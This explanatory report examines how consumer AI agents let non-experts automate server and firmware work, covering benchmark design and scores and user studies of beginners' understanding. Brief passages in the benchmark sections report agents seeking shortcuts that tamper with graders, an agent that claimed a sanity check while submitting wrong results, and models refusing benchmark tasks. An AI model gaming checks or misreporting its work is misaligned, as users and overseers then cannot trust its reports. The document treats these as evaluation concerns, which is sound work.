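# Capability overhang in consumer AI agents: how quickly non-experts gain the ability to automate system tasks

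## What do "capability overhang" and "system task" mean?

Capability overhang in consumer AI agents is the gap between what agents sold to the public can do and what people use them to do. Much of that gap is in work that used to require training. For example, a family might want a spare computer to serve its photos to every phone in the house. Before agents, someone had to choose an operating system that would run on the old machine, install it from a USB stick, and type commands into a text window called a command line. They had to give the computer a fixed address on the home network so that phones could still find it after a power cut, and set permissions so that a child's phone could show the photos but not delete them. They also had to set up backups to a second disk, since the computer might hold the only copy. None of these steps is especially hard, but each has its own vocabulary,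 and a mistake in one tends to show up somewhere else. If a phone shows no photos, the cause may be the address or the permissions.

A system task is installing, configuring, connecting, securing or repairing the servers, networks and devices that applications depend on. An embedded task is a system task on a small computer built into a device. It usually means writing firmware, the program stored permanently on a microcontroller (a cheap chip with no screen and often no operating system). To make a microcontroller read a temperature sensor, a person had to wire the right pins, find the sensor's commands in its data sheet, write a program in a language such as C, compile it for that particular chip and load it over a cable. One common sensor returns 85 °C regardless of the actual temperature if the program reads it too early, and a newcomer could spend an evening working out why.

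### How an agent does the work

An agent is an AI model that runs commands, reads the results and continues until it judges the task finished. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The photo request would go through it roughly as follows.

1. **Request.** The user types a sentence. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, adds standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, and a note of the current folder and command shell. All of this together is the prompt.
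2. **Plan.** The model generates text from the prompt. Codex gives it a tool for writing down a plan and revising it as the work goes on.
3. **Command.** The model's output is either a message for the user or a tool call, for instance a command that lists the attached disks. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command on the real machine.
4. **Output.** The harness appends whatever the command printed to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
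5. **Correction.** Suppose the printout contains an error because the photo program cannot write to the disk. The next tool call can change the disk's permissions, and the one after that can start the program again.
6. **Stop.** The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no further tool call. The message may announce success or put a question to the user.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls before that last step. "Judges the task finished" means only that the model has stopped requesting commands. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to the company's agent, Claude Code, describes the end of an ordinary cycle in similar terms and leaves the user to check the work by hand. The loop also cannot correct an error that never appears in the printed output. When a programmer asks for a fix to failing tests, the agent can rerun the tests and read the result. A photo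 server comes with no tests, and the agent gets no output from a phone in an upstairs bedroom that still cannot connect.

Long jobs carry another risk because the model can take in only so much text at once. When the record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may then be lost. For example, the summary might omit a user's instruction to leave the disk with the tax records untouched. The document recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate file.

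A chatbot that lacks tools can write the same commands, but only as text. The user has to open the command line, paste in each command, recognise whether the reply is an error, and copy the reply back into the chat. These are the third, fourth and fifth steps, where a person who has never seen a command line gets lost. Both cases can use the same model and differ only in the tools and the harness.

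The user nominally controls what the agent may do. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a command. In its automatic mode, now the default for command-line sessions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Manual approval protects only users who can understand the command. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before changing it so the user can undo the change, but Anthropic notes that this does not cover actions on remote systems, which include a home server run from a laptop.

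Two main kinds of consumer agent were on sale in late 2026. Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code run at the command line, in a desktop app, inside a code editor or on the web. They aren't limited to writing code, since Claude Code can help with anything a person could do from the command line, such as installing a photo server. The desktop app matters for people who do not program. In Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence*, the novelist and journalist Deni Ellis Béchard recalls getting stuck with earlier tools on problems that better coders could easily solve. With Claude Code, he described each problem in plain English and the agent fixed it.

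Personal assistants are the other kind. OpenAI launched its version, Dots, in September 2026 and opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month in December. A Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working while its owner is offline, according to Gulf News' *From finding deals to tracking bills*. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reported that it can also connect to the owner's PC and control it. Sellers market these assistants for errands like watching for new property listings, but a Dot can also start a Codex job itself, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Someone who has never opened a command line can therefore start a coding agent without knowing that it exists.

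### Where the word "overhang" comes from

AI forecasters first applied the word "overhang" to hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody writes the software. This mattered to forecasters because the first powerful system could then be followed by many more almost at once, whereas otherwise it would be expensive and stay rare for a while.

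The definition varied. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on a forum where much early discussion of AI risk took place, emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. A later forum post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, reports that the writer's friends gave several different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant, and advises people to define the term each time they use it or drop it. That advice is good, and it applies even more to the later phrase "capability overhang."

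"Capability overhang" first meant the abilities that language models have but nobody has tested for. In early 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) argued that a language model's general performance improves predictably as it grows, but that its specific abilities are hard to foresee. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote the paper. That November, in issue 310 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2022) discussed a list of 137 abilities that had appeared in language models as they got bigger, including arithmetic, word unscrambling and a test of Swahili proverbs. Researchers knew about these only because somebody had built a test for each one. Clark inferred that models must have other abilities that nobody had thought to test for, and called these a "capabilities overhang".

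Step-by-step reasoning was already a good example. Asking a model to reason this way before it answers often improves the answer, sometimes by a lot. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, points out that researchers published this trick 19 months after the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For a year and a half, a model that outsiders could use had been considerably more capable than anybody had shown. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Clark also wrote, in a passage that Willison (2023) reposted, that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, so nobody knew all the ways it could be misused.

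In January 2026 OpenAI popularised the phrase with a different meaning. The abilities in question were now well known, and the trouble was that most people did not use them. OpenAI worded this in three ways within four days, and the three do not quite agree:

- OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a report aimed at governments, defines the overhang as the distance between the abilities of AI tools and the use that a typical person makes of them.
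- OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) sets what AI systems can do against the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them.
- Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, places it between the people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI's programme for governments.

These differences affect how the overhang is measured. A person can use an agent to the full and get little value from it, and heavy users can be far ahead of light users while both remain well short of what the tools allow. OpenAI's estimate fits Osborne's wording best. It finds that the model does about seven times as much reasoning for heavy subscribers as for typical ones, though OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this does not capture the ceiling of what the tools can do. heise online's *OpenAI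 is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that heavier use would chiefly benefit OpenAI, a point missing from the company's report. The gap may still be real, but a definition based on how much reasoning people buy from OpenAI is a poor one to adopt. OpenAI's later *The Participation Economy* addresses value separately, using the term "conversion gap" for differences in people's ability to turn AI into useful work and income.

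From here on, this report uses "capability overhang" in its 2026 sense, to mean the gap between what available AI systems can do and what people use them to do. Clark's undiscovered abilities are still relevant, because users find it hard to tell an ability nobody has discovered from one they just haven't used. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, complained in autumn 2026 that people barely use what current models can do and often do not understand it. He had not known that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a demanding 3D modelling program, until it did so while making him a book trailer. This was effectively a discovery for Mollick, though it would not have been for anyone who had already tested the model on Blender.

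The word "overhang" has lasted because all of these meanings describe a missing piece that takes few resources to supply compared with what has already built up. Once that piece arrives, things can change fast without any new advance in the underlying technology.

### Measuring the gap

In a hypothetical group of 100 households that would like a photo server, an agent could set one up correctly for 90 if it worked from an engineer's written specification. If household members made the request in their own words, 60 would end up with a working server. Only 3 have tried it and got one. The overhang is the difference between 90 and 3, and it has two parts with different causes. Thirty households would not get a working server because of what the user fails to ask for, notice or check, and better instructions or a better agent might help them. The other 57 could get one now, but have never heard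 that it is possible, do not trust the agent with the job or have not got round to it.

To measure how much the agent helped, we need to compare these households with similar ones that didn't have it. Suppose another 100 households try with only a search engine and the manuals, and 10 succeed, compared with 60 of the 100 that had the agent. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when given an AI tool, compared with similar people without it. Here it is 50 percentage points. Success also became six times as likely, but a ratio can make a small gain look large, since a rise from 1 household in 100 to 6 is also sixfold.

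An average like this can hide who gained. Suppose 50 of the 100 households in each group include someone who has tinkered with computers. Without the agent, 10 of those 50 succeed and none of the others do. With it, 45 of the 50 succeed, as do 15 of the others. The total still rises from 10 to 60, but the success rate rises by 70 percentage points in households with a tinkerer and by 30 in the rest.

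| Households that succeed | Without an agent | With an agent | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a tinkerer (50) | 10 | 45 | 70 points |
| Without one (50) | 0 | 15 | 30 points |
| All (100) | 10 | 60 | 50 points |

The skill floor is the lowest level of skill at which a person can complete a given task with the tools available. One lucky novice should not set the floor, so a sensible rule is to place it at the skill level where half the people succeed. By that rule, the agent has lowered the floor to roughly the level of the tinkerers, and the newcomers are still below it. Uplift can be large even when the floor remains above beginners' level, so a headline uplift figure alone cannot show that "anyone" can now do a task.

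Studies are often careless about who counts as unskilled. A non-expert lacks training or practice in the task at hand, whatever their skill elsewhere. A non-programmer does not write code but may still be skilled at a system task. For example, a network technician who has never written a program could set up the photo server in a morning. A beginner has taken up a task but made only a few attempts at it. A web developer loading firmware onto a microcontroller for the first time is both a beginner and a non-expert at that task, despite being a professional programmer. If a trial recruits computing students as "novices" while a set of usage records counts everybody outside software jobs as "non-technical", the two results describe different people.

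A non-expert's success can depend on skill gained elsewhere. Mollick was a non-expert in Blender and, by his own account, made no production decisions on the trailer. But the book was his, so he could tell within seconds that the first version was more ominous than the text. Béchard had tried several tools for building software in plain English over the years before he found one that suited him, so he had practice that a first-time user of such an app lacks.

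## What can agents do on servers and microcontrollers without help?

In most tests, researchers give an agent a written goal and a machine to work on, and nobody answers its questions or points out its mistakes before it stops. A set of such tasks with automatic grading is called a benchmark. In the photo-server example, the figure of 90 households in 100 would come from a benchmark. Agents reached about that level on command-line work in autumn 2026, on a benchmark with hard but not extreme tasks. The best models do at least as well on firmware, provided they can try out the device as well as write code for it.

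### How Terminal-Bench sets and grades a task

The usual test of command-line work is Terminal-Bench, which a team led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute launched in May 2025. It began with 80 tasks, including configuring networks, analysing data and fixing security holes, and later versions kept the same basic structure. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a paper on training models for command-line work, lists four parts to a task: a written instruction, a prepared machine, a set of tests and a reference solution that proves the task is possible.

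One early task is called configure-git-webserver. Git is the program most software teams use to store and share versions of their files, and a web server sends pages to browsers. Suppose the instruction is to set up the machine so that when the user sends it a web page with Git, anyone on the network can open that page. The test software creates a container, a sealed-off copy of a small Linux machine that exists only for this attempt. The agent gets the instruction and a command line. It might install the web server, create a place for Git to store files, and write a short script that copies each new page into the folder the web server reads from.

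When the agent stops, the test software runs checks that the agent has not seen. For this task, it could send a page containing a known phrase, request the page over the network and compare the reply. The task counts as solved only if every check passes. The agent's method doesn't matter, so a solution that uses different software from the reference can also pass. An agent that installed everything correctly but didn't start the web server would fail.

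Getting the Git server working was hard for agents in 2025. That June, Terminal-Bench (2025) compared Claude Code, then running Anthropic's Opus 4 model, with the first-place agent, which came from the command-line software company Warp. Each agent had five attempts at every task. Warp's agent got the Git server working at least once, but Claude Code never did.

The grading has to be hard to fool, because agents sometimes look for shortcuts. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that before the team uses a task, the reference solution must pass, while an agent that does nothing and an agent told to cheat must both fail. Since version 3.0, the tests have run in a separate container that receives only the agent's finished work, which blocks many ways of tampering with the grader.

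Independent tests matter because an agent's own report of success can be badly wrong. In one task from the first release, the agent had to fit two known peaks in a light spectrum but assumed the wrong units for the data. It said it was doing a sanity check, then submitted peaks with negative heights.

### Why the scores went up, down and up again

| Version | Released | Tasks | Best score | Fable 5 in Claude Code |
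|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | 52% (June 2025) | – |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 87–91% (autumn 2026) | 83.8% |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | 34.4% at release, later 42.7% | 33.8% |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 64.8% | 44.5% |
| 4.1 | late 2026 | – | 71.2% | – |

The range of scores for version 2.1 comes from three testers. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* by Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the project, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 87.4%. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 87.6%, and Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 91.4%. Part of the spread comes from the harness. In Snorkel AI's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% in Terminus 2, the project's own plain agent, and 65.8% in Gemini CLI. For version 4.1, Snorkel AI lists an entry called Copilot Fusion at 71.2%, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, both at 65.8%.

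The best scores can't be read as a single trend, as the last column of the table shows. Fable 5 ran in the same agent each time, but its score fell by 50 points between versions 2.1 and 3.0 and then rose by almost 11 on version 4.0.

The score fell because the tasks changed. Terminal-Bench moved to version 3.0 because the leading models had bunched near the top of the old test, and the new version broadened the work to seven domains. Agents now had to produce outputs such as engineering drawings, sheet music and computer-checked proofs, as well as database snapshots and disk images. The median task contains 20 files and about 4,000 lines of code. The 34% score covers that whole mixture, so it does not mean that agents fail at two-thirds of server jobs, and it is very weak evidence of how they would do on a photo server.

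The rise came largely from maintenance of the benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave agents a flat limit of eight hours per task, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. It dropped two because every model in the latest generation solved them every time, a change that would lower scores by itself, and two others because models refused to do them. Not every model gained from the changes, and Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 fell from 14.6% to 12.4%.

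Fixing faulty benchmark tasks can raise an agent's score considerably. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 to make version 2.1. One task asked for a query in one database language while its tests expected another. Others allowed too little time or memory for even the reference solution to finish reliably. After the repairs, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose from 58% to 70%.

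The team now numbers its versions to show what changed. A new first digit means that testers must run the agents again, while a new second digit means that they only need to regrade the saved work. Version 4.1 should therefore differ from 4.0 only in its grading, and Opus 5.5's score rose only one point between them, from 64.8% to 65.8%.

Comparisons within one version are much safer. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives results for 23 models on the same 66 tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released in late May 2026, solved 23.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, released four months later in late September, solved 64.8%. Some of the gain could come from models having seen the tasks in training, since the tasks are public and the team can only ask developers to leave them out. That is unlikely to explain a gain of 41 points, though, and the same models also improved on tests of other kinds of work.

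The score of about 90% on version 2.1 is the better guide for an ordinary household server. But it is an average over scientific computing, security, data analysis and system administration, so the score for configuring servers alone could be somewhat higher or lower.

### Tasks from recordings of real sessions

Benchmark tasks written by experts tend to be puzzles. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *TerminalWorld* by starting with 80,870 recordings of command-line sessions that programmers had posted on a public site called asciinema. They used AI models to work backwards from each recording to a goal, a machine on which the session would run again, and tests of the result. Most recordings were dropped during this process, leaving 1,530 tasks. Four of the researchers then checked 200 of these by hand, favouring longer sessions and more specialised tools.

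The eight models in the study solved between 49% and 62.5% of those 200 tasks, with Opus 4.7 scoring highest. They ranked quite differently on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 83%, compared with 53.5% here. Chu and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.20 between the two tests and conclude that expert-written benchmarks can overstate ability on real work. They may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence because, with only eight models, a measured 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

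Averaged over the eight models, agents solved 87.5% of the environment-setup tasks (installing software and getting it to run), 78.1% of the tasks in building and testing software, and about 39% of the debugging tasks. Opus 4.7 solved 83.3% of the cloud and infrastructure tasks. Each of these rates is based on a small number of tasks, but the pattern fits the loop that agents work in, because a failed installation usually prints an error that the agent can read.

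Agents often failed because they did not think of the right tool. In 55% of failed attempts, the agent never ran a specialised program that the reference solution relied on. One task needed a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents, and the machine already had two programs for making such files. The agent spent 56 rounds trying to build the file byte by byte. An experienced user would have looked for a DjVu program first, but a beginner who didn't know such programs existed could not have suggested it. Failed attempts also used 3.3 times as much text as successful ones on average, so an agent that has been running for a long time isn't necessarily making progress.

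The TerminalWorld scores are from spring 2026 and have probably risen since. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.7 scored 66% and Opus 5.5 later scored 88%, both with the Terminus 2 harness.

### Why firmware that compiles can fail

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but it has no information about the parts connected to the chip. A program controls those parts largely through registers, small memory slots in which single bits act as switches, and code that sets the wrong bit still compiles. So does code that sends a high voltage to turn on a light wired to come on at low voltage, or that divides a sensor's reading by the wrong number. Code with timing mistakes, such as reading a sensor too early, also compiles.

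Server software usually produces an error message when something is wrong, but a microcontroller with a bad setting will often keep running and output a number that may look reasonable.

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters on a virtual workbench. Its software imitates four kinds of microcontroller closely enough to run the same file a person would load onto the physical chip. It connects the simulated chip to models of 41 parts, such as sensors, displays and motors, and simulates the electrical circuit and wireless connections. Agents operate the workbench by typing three commands. "Set" changes a physical condition such as temperature, "do" performs an action such as pressing a button, and "read" returns what a pin, a display or the device's text output is showing.

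The benchmark has 598 tasks based on 117 device descriptions, most of which are repeated across six combinations of chip and programming framework. The grader follows a hidden timetable of inputs and checks, and a task fails if any check fails. For example, the grader might set a temperature sensor to 31 °C, press a button one second later, and check after another second that the display shows 31, the alarm light is on and the text output matches.

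Zhao and colleagues ran eight models on every task under three conditions, for a total of 14,352 runs. In the first, the agent got only the compiler's messages. In the second, it could also run the program and read the text the device printed. In the third, it could use all three commands to press buttons, change sensor inputs and look at the parts as well.

| What the agent could see and do | Tasks passed |
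|---|---|
| Compiler messages only | 79.9% |
| Also run the program and read its printed text | 80.8% |
| Also change inputs and inspect the parts | 89.1% |

With only a compiler, agents produced firmware that compiled in 99.7% of tasks, but 19.9% of the firmware that compiled failed when the grader ran it. A person who took successful compilation as proof that the firmware worked would have missed these failures.

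Models varied widely around that average. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of tasks with the full workbench and failed only a few percent more with the compiler alone. The failure rate for compiled firmware ranged from 6.7% for the best model to 39% for the worst. Two smaller models each failed 73% of the tasks on Zephyr, a small operating system for microcontrollers that requires more specialised knowledge. On the chip used in the classic Arduino Uno board, where beginners are more likely to start, every model but one passed at least 92% of the tasks with the full workbench, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed all of them.

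### The ultraviolet sensor

Reading the device's printed text improved the score by less than one point, which is surprising because many hobbyists debug that way. The text can mislead, as one task shows. The firmware had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light every second and report both readings. In its first attempt, the agent wrote the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and the ultraviolet reading was always zero.

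When the agent could only compile the program, it saw no errors and submitted the broken code. When it could run the program, the device kept printing an ultraviolet reading of 0 and an ordinary light reading of 45,000. A working sensor would give the same readings indoors, where there is hardly any ultraviolet light. The agent took them as confirmation and submitted the same mistake.

With the full workbench, the agent set the ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the ordinary light to 49,380. Two seconds later, the device's ordinary light reading had changed to 49,380, but it still printed zero for ultraviolet. The agent concluded that the sensor had never switched modes, corrected the bit and reran the test, and the device printed 1,500.

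The same thing happened across the benchmark. With printed text, agents fixed 7.1% of the tasks but broke another 6.1% that they would otherwise have passed. Controlling the inputs helped most with parts that respond to the physical world. Among tasks with analogue inputs such as knobs, agents solved 29% of those they had failed with the compiler alone when they had printed text, and 83% when they could control the inputs. The figures were closer, at 21% and 27%, for tasks in which the device communicated over a network, because a network exchange already prints messages when something goes wrong.

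Most agents cannot cover a board's sensor, hold it in sunlight or press the button, as a person at the desk can. A consumer agent that can load a program onto a plugged-in board and read the board's text output is in the middle condition of the experiment. Its user has to perform the physical actions and know which ones are worth trying, such as shining a light on the sensor.

Zhao and colleagues examined 501 runs that failed even with full access to the workbench. In 96.8% of them, the agent had tested its program with changing inputs. In 43%, the agent overlooked evidence of the bug in its own test output. In another 35%, it tried normal inputs but never the unusual one that would have exposed the bug.

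### How much weaker checks let through

Earlier research often judged firmware by weaker standards, so some of its success rates are too high. Zhao and colleagues ran their own tests on programs that had met either of two such standards. Of the programs that compiled, 29% to 39% were broken, depending on the chip. Of those that passed a check based on messages the AI model had itself added to the program, 25% to 38% were broken.

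Of the programs that the weaker checks accepted, 25% to 39% were broken. The paper sometimes incorrectly describes this as the checks accepting 25% to 39% of broken firmware, which makes them sound better than they are. A check that tests only whether the code compiles would accept nearly all the broken firmware in this study, since nearly all of it compiled.

The strict tests are useful only if the simulation matches real devices. The researchers wired up physical circuits for 30 tasks and loaded one passing and one failing program for each. The real boards agreed with the simulation on 59 of the 60 programs, and every program that passed in simulation worked. The exception was a compass program that skipped one of the three readings the chip's data sheet requires. It failed in simulation but ran on the physical board, which had a cheap copy of the compass chip that did not need all three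 readings. Hobbyists buy a lot of copied parts, and some will have stricter requirements than the original, which a simulation built from the official data sheet would miss.

### Other tests of firmware

EmbedAgent, a 2025 benchmark, used a browser-based simulator with nine simple parts, such as lights and buttons, and no sensors that send coded data. The simulator had to hold every state for two seconds, so it could not catch fine timing errors. The model got one attempt, either with or without one chance to fix compiler errors, and never used the simulator to find its own bugs.

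Much of the apparent weakness of AI models on firmware came from asking them only once. Zhao and colleagues applied EmbedAgent's method to modern models on the EmbedGym tasks that use the Arduino framework. With the chance to repair compiler errors, three models averaged 77%, 83% and 90%. Letting them work in a loop and search for the right software libraries, without a workbench, raised those averages to 81%, 95% and 94%. As ordinary agents with the full workbench, they averaged 90%, 99% and 97%.

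IoT-SkillsBench, from 2026, ran its tests on physical boards, so its results don't depend on a simulator's accuracy. It covered three boards and 23 kinds of part, and checked whether written advice about the hardware helped the models. The models got one attempt with no feedback from the running device, so the benchmark measures what a model can write from knowledge and provides little evidence about agents that can test and correct their own work.

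*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks with simple hardware but hard control decisions. In each, a simulated controller had to run something like a pump, a heater or a pressure vessel. In the easiest, the pump must turn on when the tank's level drops below 30, turn off when it rises above 80, and stay as it was in between. It must also turn off if the level sensor sends nothing for more than a second. Seven models tried each task three times under each of four conditions, for 420 runs.

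| Passes out of 15 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no test tools | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| The agent tests its own work | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Told pass or fail after each attempt | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Told what went wrong | 14 | 11 | 10 |

Letting agents test their own work hardly helped, but this is only weak evidence against EmbedGym, because 15 runs per cell are far too few to detect a gain of nine points. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only differences of about 45 points. The table does suggest that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B could repair a controller when told it was wrong but was poor at finding this out for itself. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that an agent can easily write tests for the two obvious thresholds, see them pass, and miss the rule about the middle range or the silent sensor. EmbedGym's agents made the same kind of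 mistake when they tested only normal inputs.

The hardest task was controlling a filter tank that had to filter, settle and drain in order and start again if something disturbed it. When agents tested their own work, only GPT-5.4 solved it, in two attempts out of three. GPT-5.4 was already several versions old when the study appeared in October 2026, so this result doesn't show the limits of current models. The five tasks also leave out most of what goes wrong on a real board, such as mixed-up pins and wrongly set registers, because the controller exchanges plain text messages with the simulated tank.

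### What the benchmarks take for granted

All these tests start with a written goal that people have worked hard to make clear. Terminal-Bench has domain experts look for gaps between the instruction and the tests. TerminalWorld's instructions name the exact file in which the result must appear, and EmbedGym's give the device's behaviour, the interval between readings and the output format. Good agents fail when the instructions are unclear, which is one reason repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores. A person who asks for "a server for our photos" has not said whether it should work away from home or what should happen when the disk fills up, and may not know that they need to decide.

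Benchmark agents also start in a fresh container where someone has already shown that the task can be done. Chu and colleagues discarded every recording that depended on Windows, commercial software or dead web addresses, and about half of the sessions they tried to recreate never ran successfully. A spare computer, by contrast, may have a failing disk or an unusual network card. Even in a controlled setting, nine tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed repair because something they relied on over the internet had changed.

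Firmware benchmarks also start from correct wiring. In EmbedGym, the agent gets a table showing which pin connects to which part, and the simulated circuit always matches the table. For the physical checks, a person assembled each circuit from a wiring sheet, loaded the firmware and confirmed that it worked, which took 2.6 minutes on average. If a beginner swaps two wires, the sensor returns meaningless readings even though the program is correct. The agent sees only those readings and may rewrite firmware that was already right.

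## How much do assistants help beginners in controlled studies?

People usually finish more of a technical task with an AI assistant than without one, and in some studies less experienced participants catch up with more experienced ones. But nearly all participants already had technical training, and many could not explain or check what they had made. So the evidence applies mostly to people like the tinkerers in the photo-server example, and hardly at all to households where nobody has opened a command line.

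A controlled study gives people the same task and time limit but varies the help they get. If researchers assign the help at random, the study is a randomised trial, and a large difference in results probably comes from the help rather than from differences between the people.

### Building a radio sensor with GPT-4

*Exploring and Characterizing Large Language Models For Embedded System Development and Debugging* (Englhardt, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study on microcontrollers. Fifteen people each got a laptop, a kit of boards, sensors and wires, and four graded tasks. They worked without GPT-4, with GPT-4 in a browser, or with GPT-4 and a written guide to using it, and the condition varied from task to task. GPT-4 had no tools, so participants wired the parts, loaded the programs and pasted any errors back into the chat themselves.

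In one task, participants had 40 minutes to connect a temperature, humidity and pressure sensor to an Arduino board and send its readings by radio to a second board. The five people with GPT-4 and the guide all scored 100%, while those without GPT-4 averaged 25%. Englhardt and colleagues call this a rise in the "success rate", but 25% is an average score, which could mean that one person in four finished or that everyone got a quarter of the way. Five people is also a very small sample. If the true chance of success with the guide were 60%, all five would still succeed about one time in 13.

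Participants did much worse on the heart-rate monitor, averaging 37% across all conditions. They had to read a pulse sensor and send its signal over Bluetooth. Many told GPT-4 that they had an analog heart rate sensor, and it regularly wrote programs that ran but wrongly treated the sensor's raw waveform as a finished heart rate. One participant doubted that GPT-4 had made the task any easier, because the system was so hard to explain to it.

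All 15 participants in this study had a background in electrical engineering or computer science, so it does not show that complete novices can build electronics with AI, even though its abstract mentions users "with zero hardware or C/C++ experience". The participant whom Englhardt and colleagues quote on having no hardware experience was new to hardware and did not know what it meant to connect something to ground, but was an experienced programmer. This person began by telling GPT-4 that they would split the job into two parts and do the sensor first. Programmers habitually split a job into parts that can be tested separately, but someone from outside the field might not have thought of it.

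Englhardt and colleagues credit much of the success on the radio task to their guide, in which they told people to name the exact parts they were using, paste in compiler errors, describe precisely how the device misbehaved, and start a new chat after repeated failures. Agents now do some of this unprompted, such as reading compiler errors, and can break up a job, so the same 15 people would probably do better today.

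Good instructions can also help beginners a lot without AI. *Bluetooth sensors in phyphox with Arduino and MicroPython* (2025) describes a lab course in which 36 students received a microcontroller board, a distance sensor, a wiring diagram and sample code. All 36 got a working plot of distance against time, including those who had never programmed. Their task was easier than the radio sensor task because they were given the wiring and most of the code. Hobby sites publish similar instructions for many popular parts, so the measured uplift from an agent depends heavily on whether the comparison group gets such instructions.

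### Working code that its owner does not know

Later studies also tested whether people understood what they had made. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. They randomly assigned half the students to an agent that edited their files directly and half to a chatbot that gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

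The agent users finished faster and made more accurate games. Each student then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
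| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the question about the two snippets, so the agent users barely recognised their own code. But they predicted the effect of a change as well as the chatbot users did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that the agent users understood how the site behaved without knowing the code. For somebody running a home server, understanding how the system behaves would be more useful than knowing its code.

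The study also compares "novices" with "experts", but these are students who scored lower and higher on a 12-question quiz about web programming. The students had been coding for 5.4 years on average. Among the agent users, novices submitted games as accurate as the experts' but understood them less. Among the chatbot users, students with better quiz scores also made better games.

The agent may have evened out the students' results partly because the task required little skill from them. The researchers had written out every rule of the game, and 25 of the 27 agent users pasted those rules into their prompts. Benchmarks also supply a written goal, but a household that wants a photo server doesn't have one. Skill may matter more when users have to describe the task themselves. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, 2026) tested 100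 students on building software by prompt alone. Students with better writing skills did better, and so did those with higher achievement in computer science, even after allowing for general cognitive ability.

Balepur and colleagues then gave all the students 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, using only the limited chatbot. The former agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, but the study was small, and the true difference could be anywhere from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. The researchers estimated that starting from better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points, while knowing that code less well lowered them by about 20. These two estimates are only suggestive, because the researchers randomly assigned who got the agent but could not randomly assign who understood the code.

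Most other experiments also find that AI help reduces understanding, though by widely varying amounts. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short Java program themselves and produced another with an AI chat. The researchers then planted errors in both programs. Participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves, and took 20% less time. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. The paper also cites a study of 52 developers learning an unfamiliar code library, in which those with AI help did worse on a later quiz, and a study of 21 people that found no major difference.

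AI can help people complete much more of a task with only a small loss in their understanding of the code. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes an experiment in which Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested 69 students, researchers and professional developers. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, while median correctness on questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. Many people would accept that loss of understanding for a hobby project.

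### Finished work that is wrong

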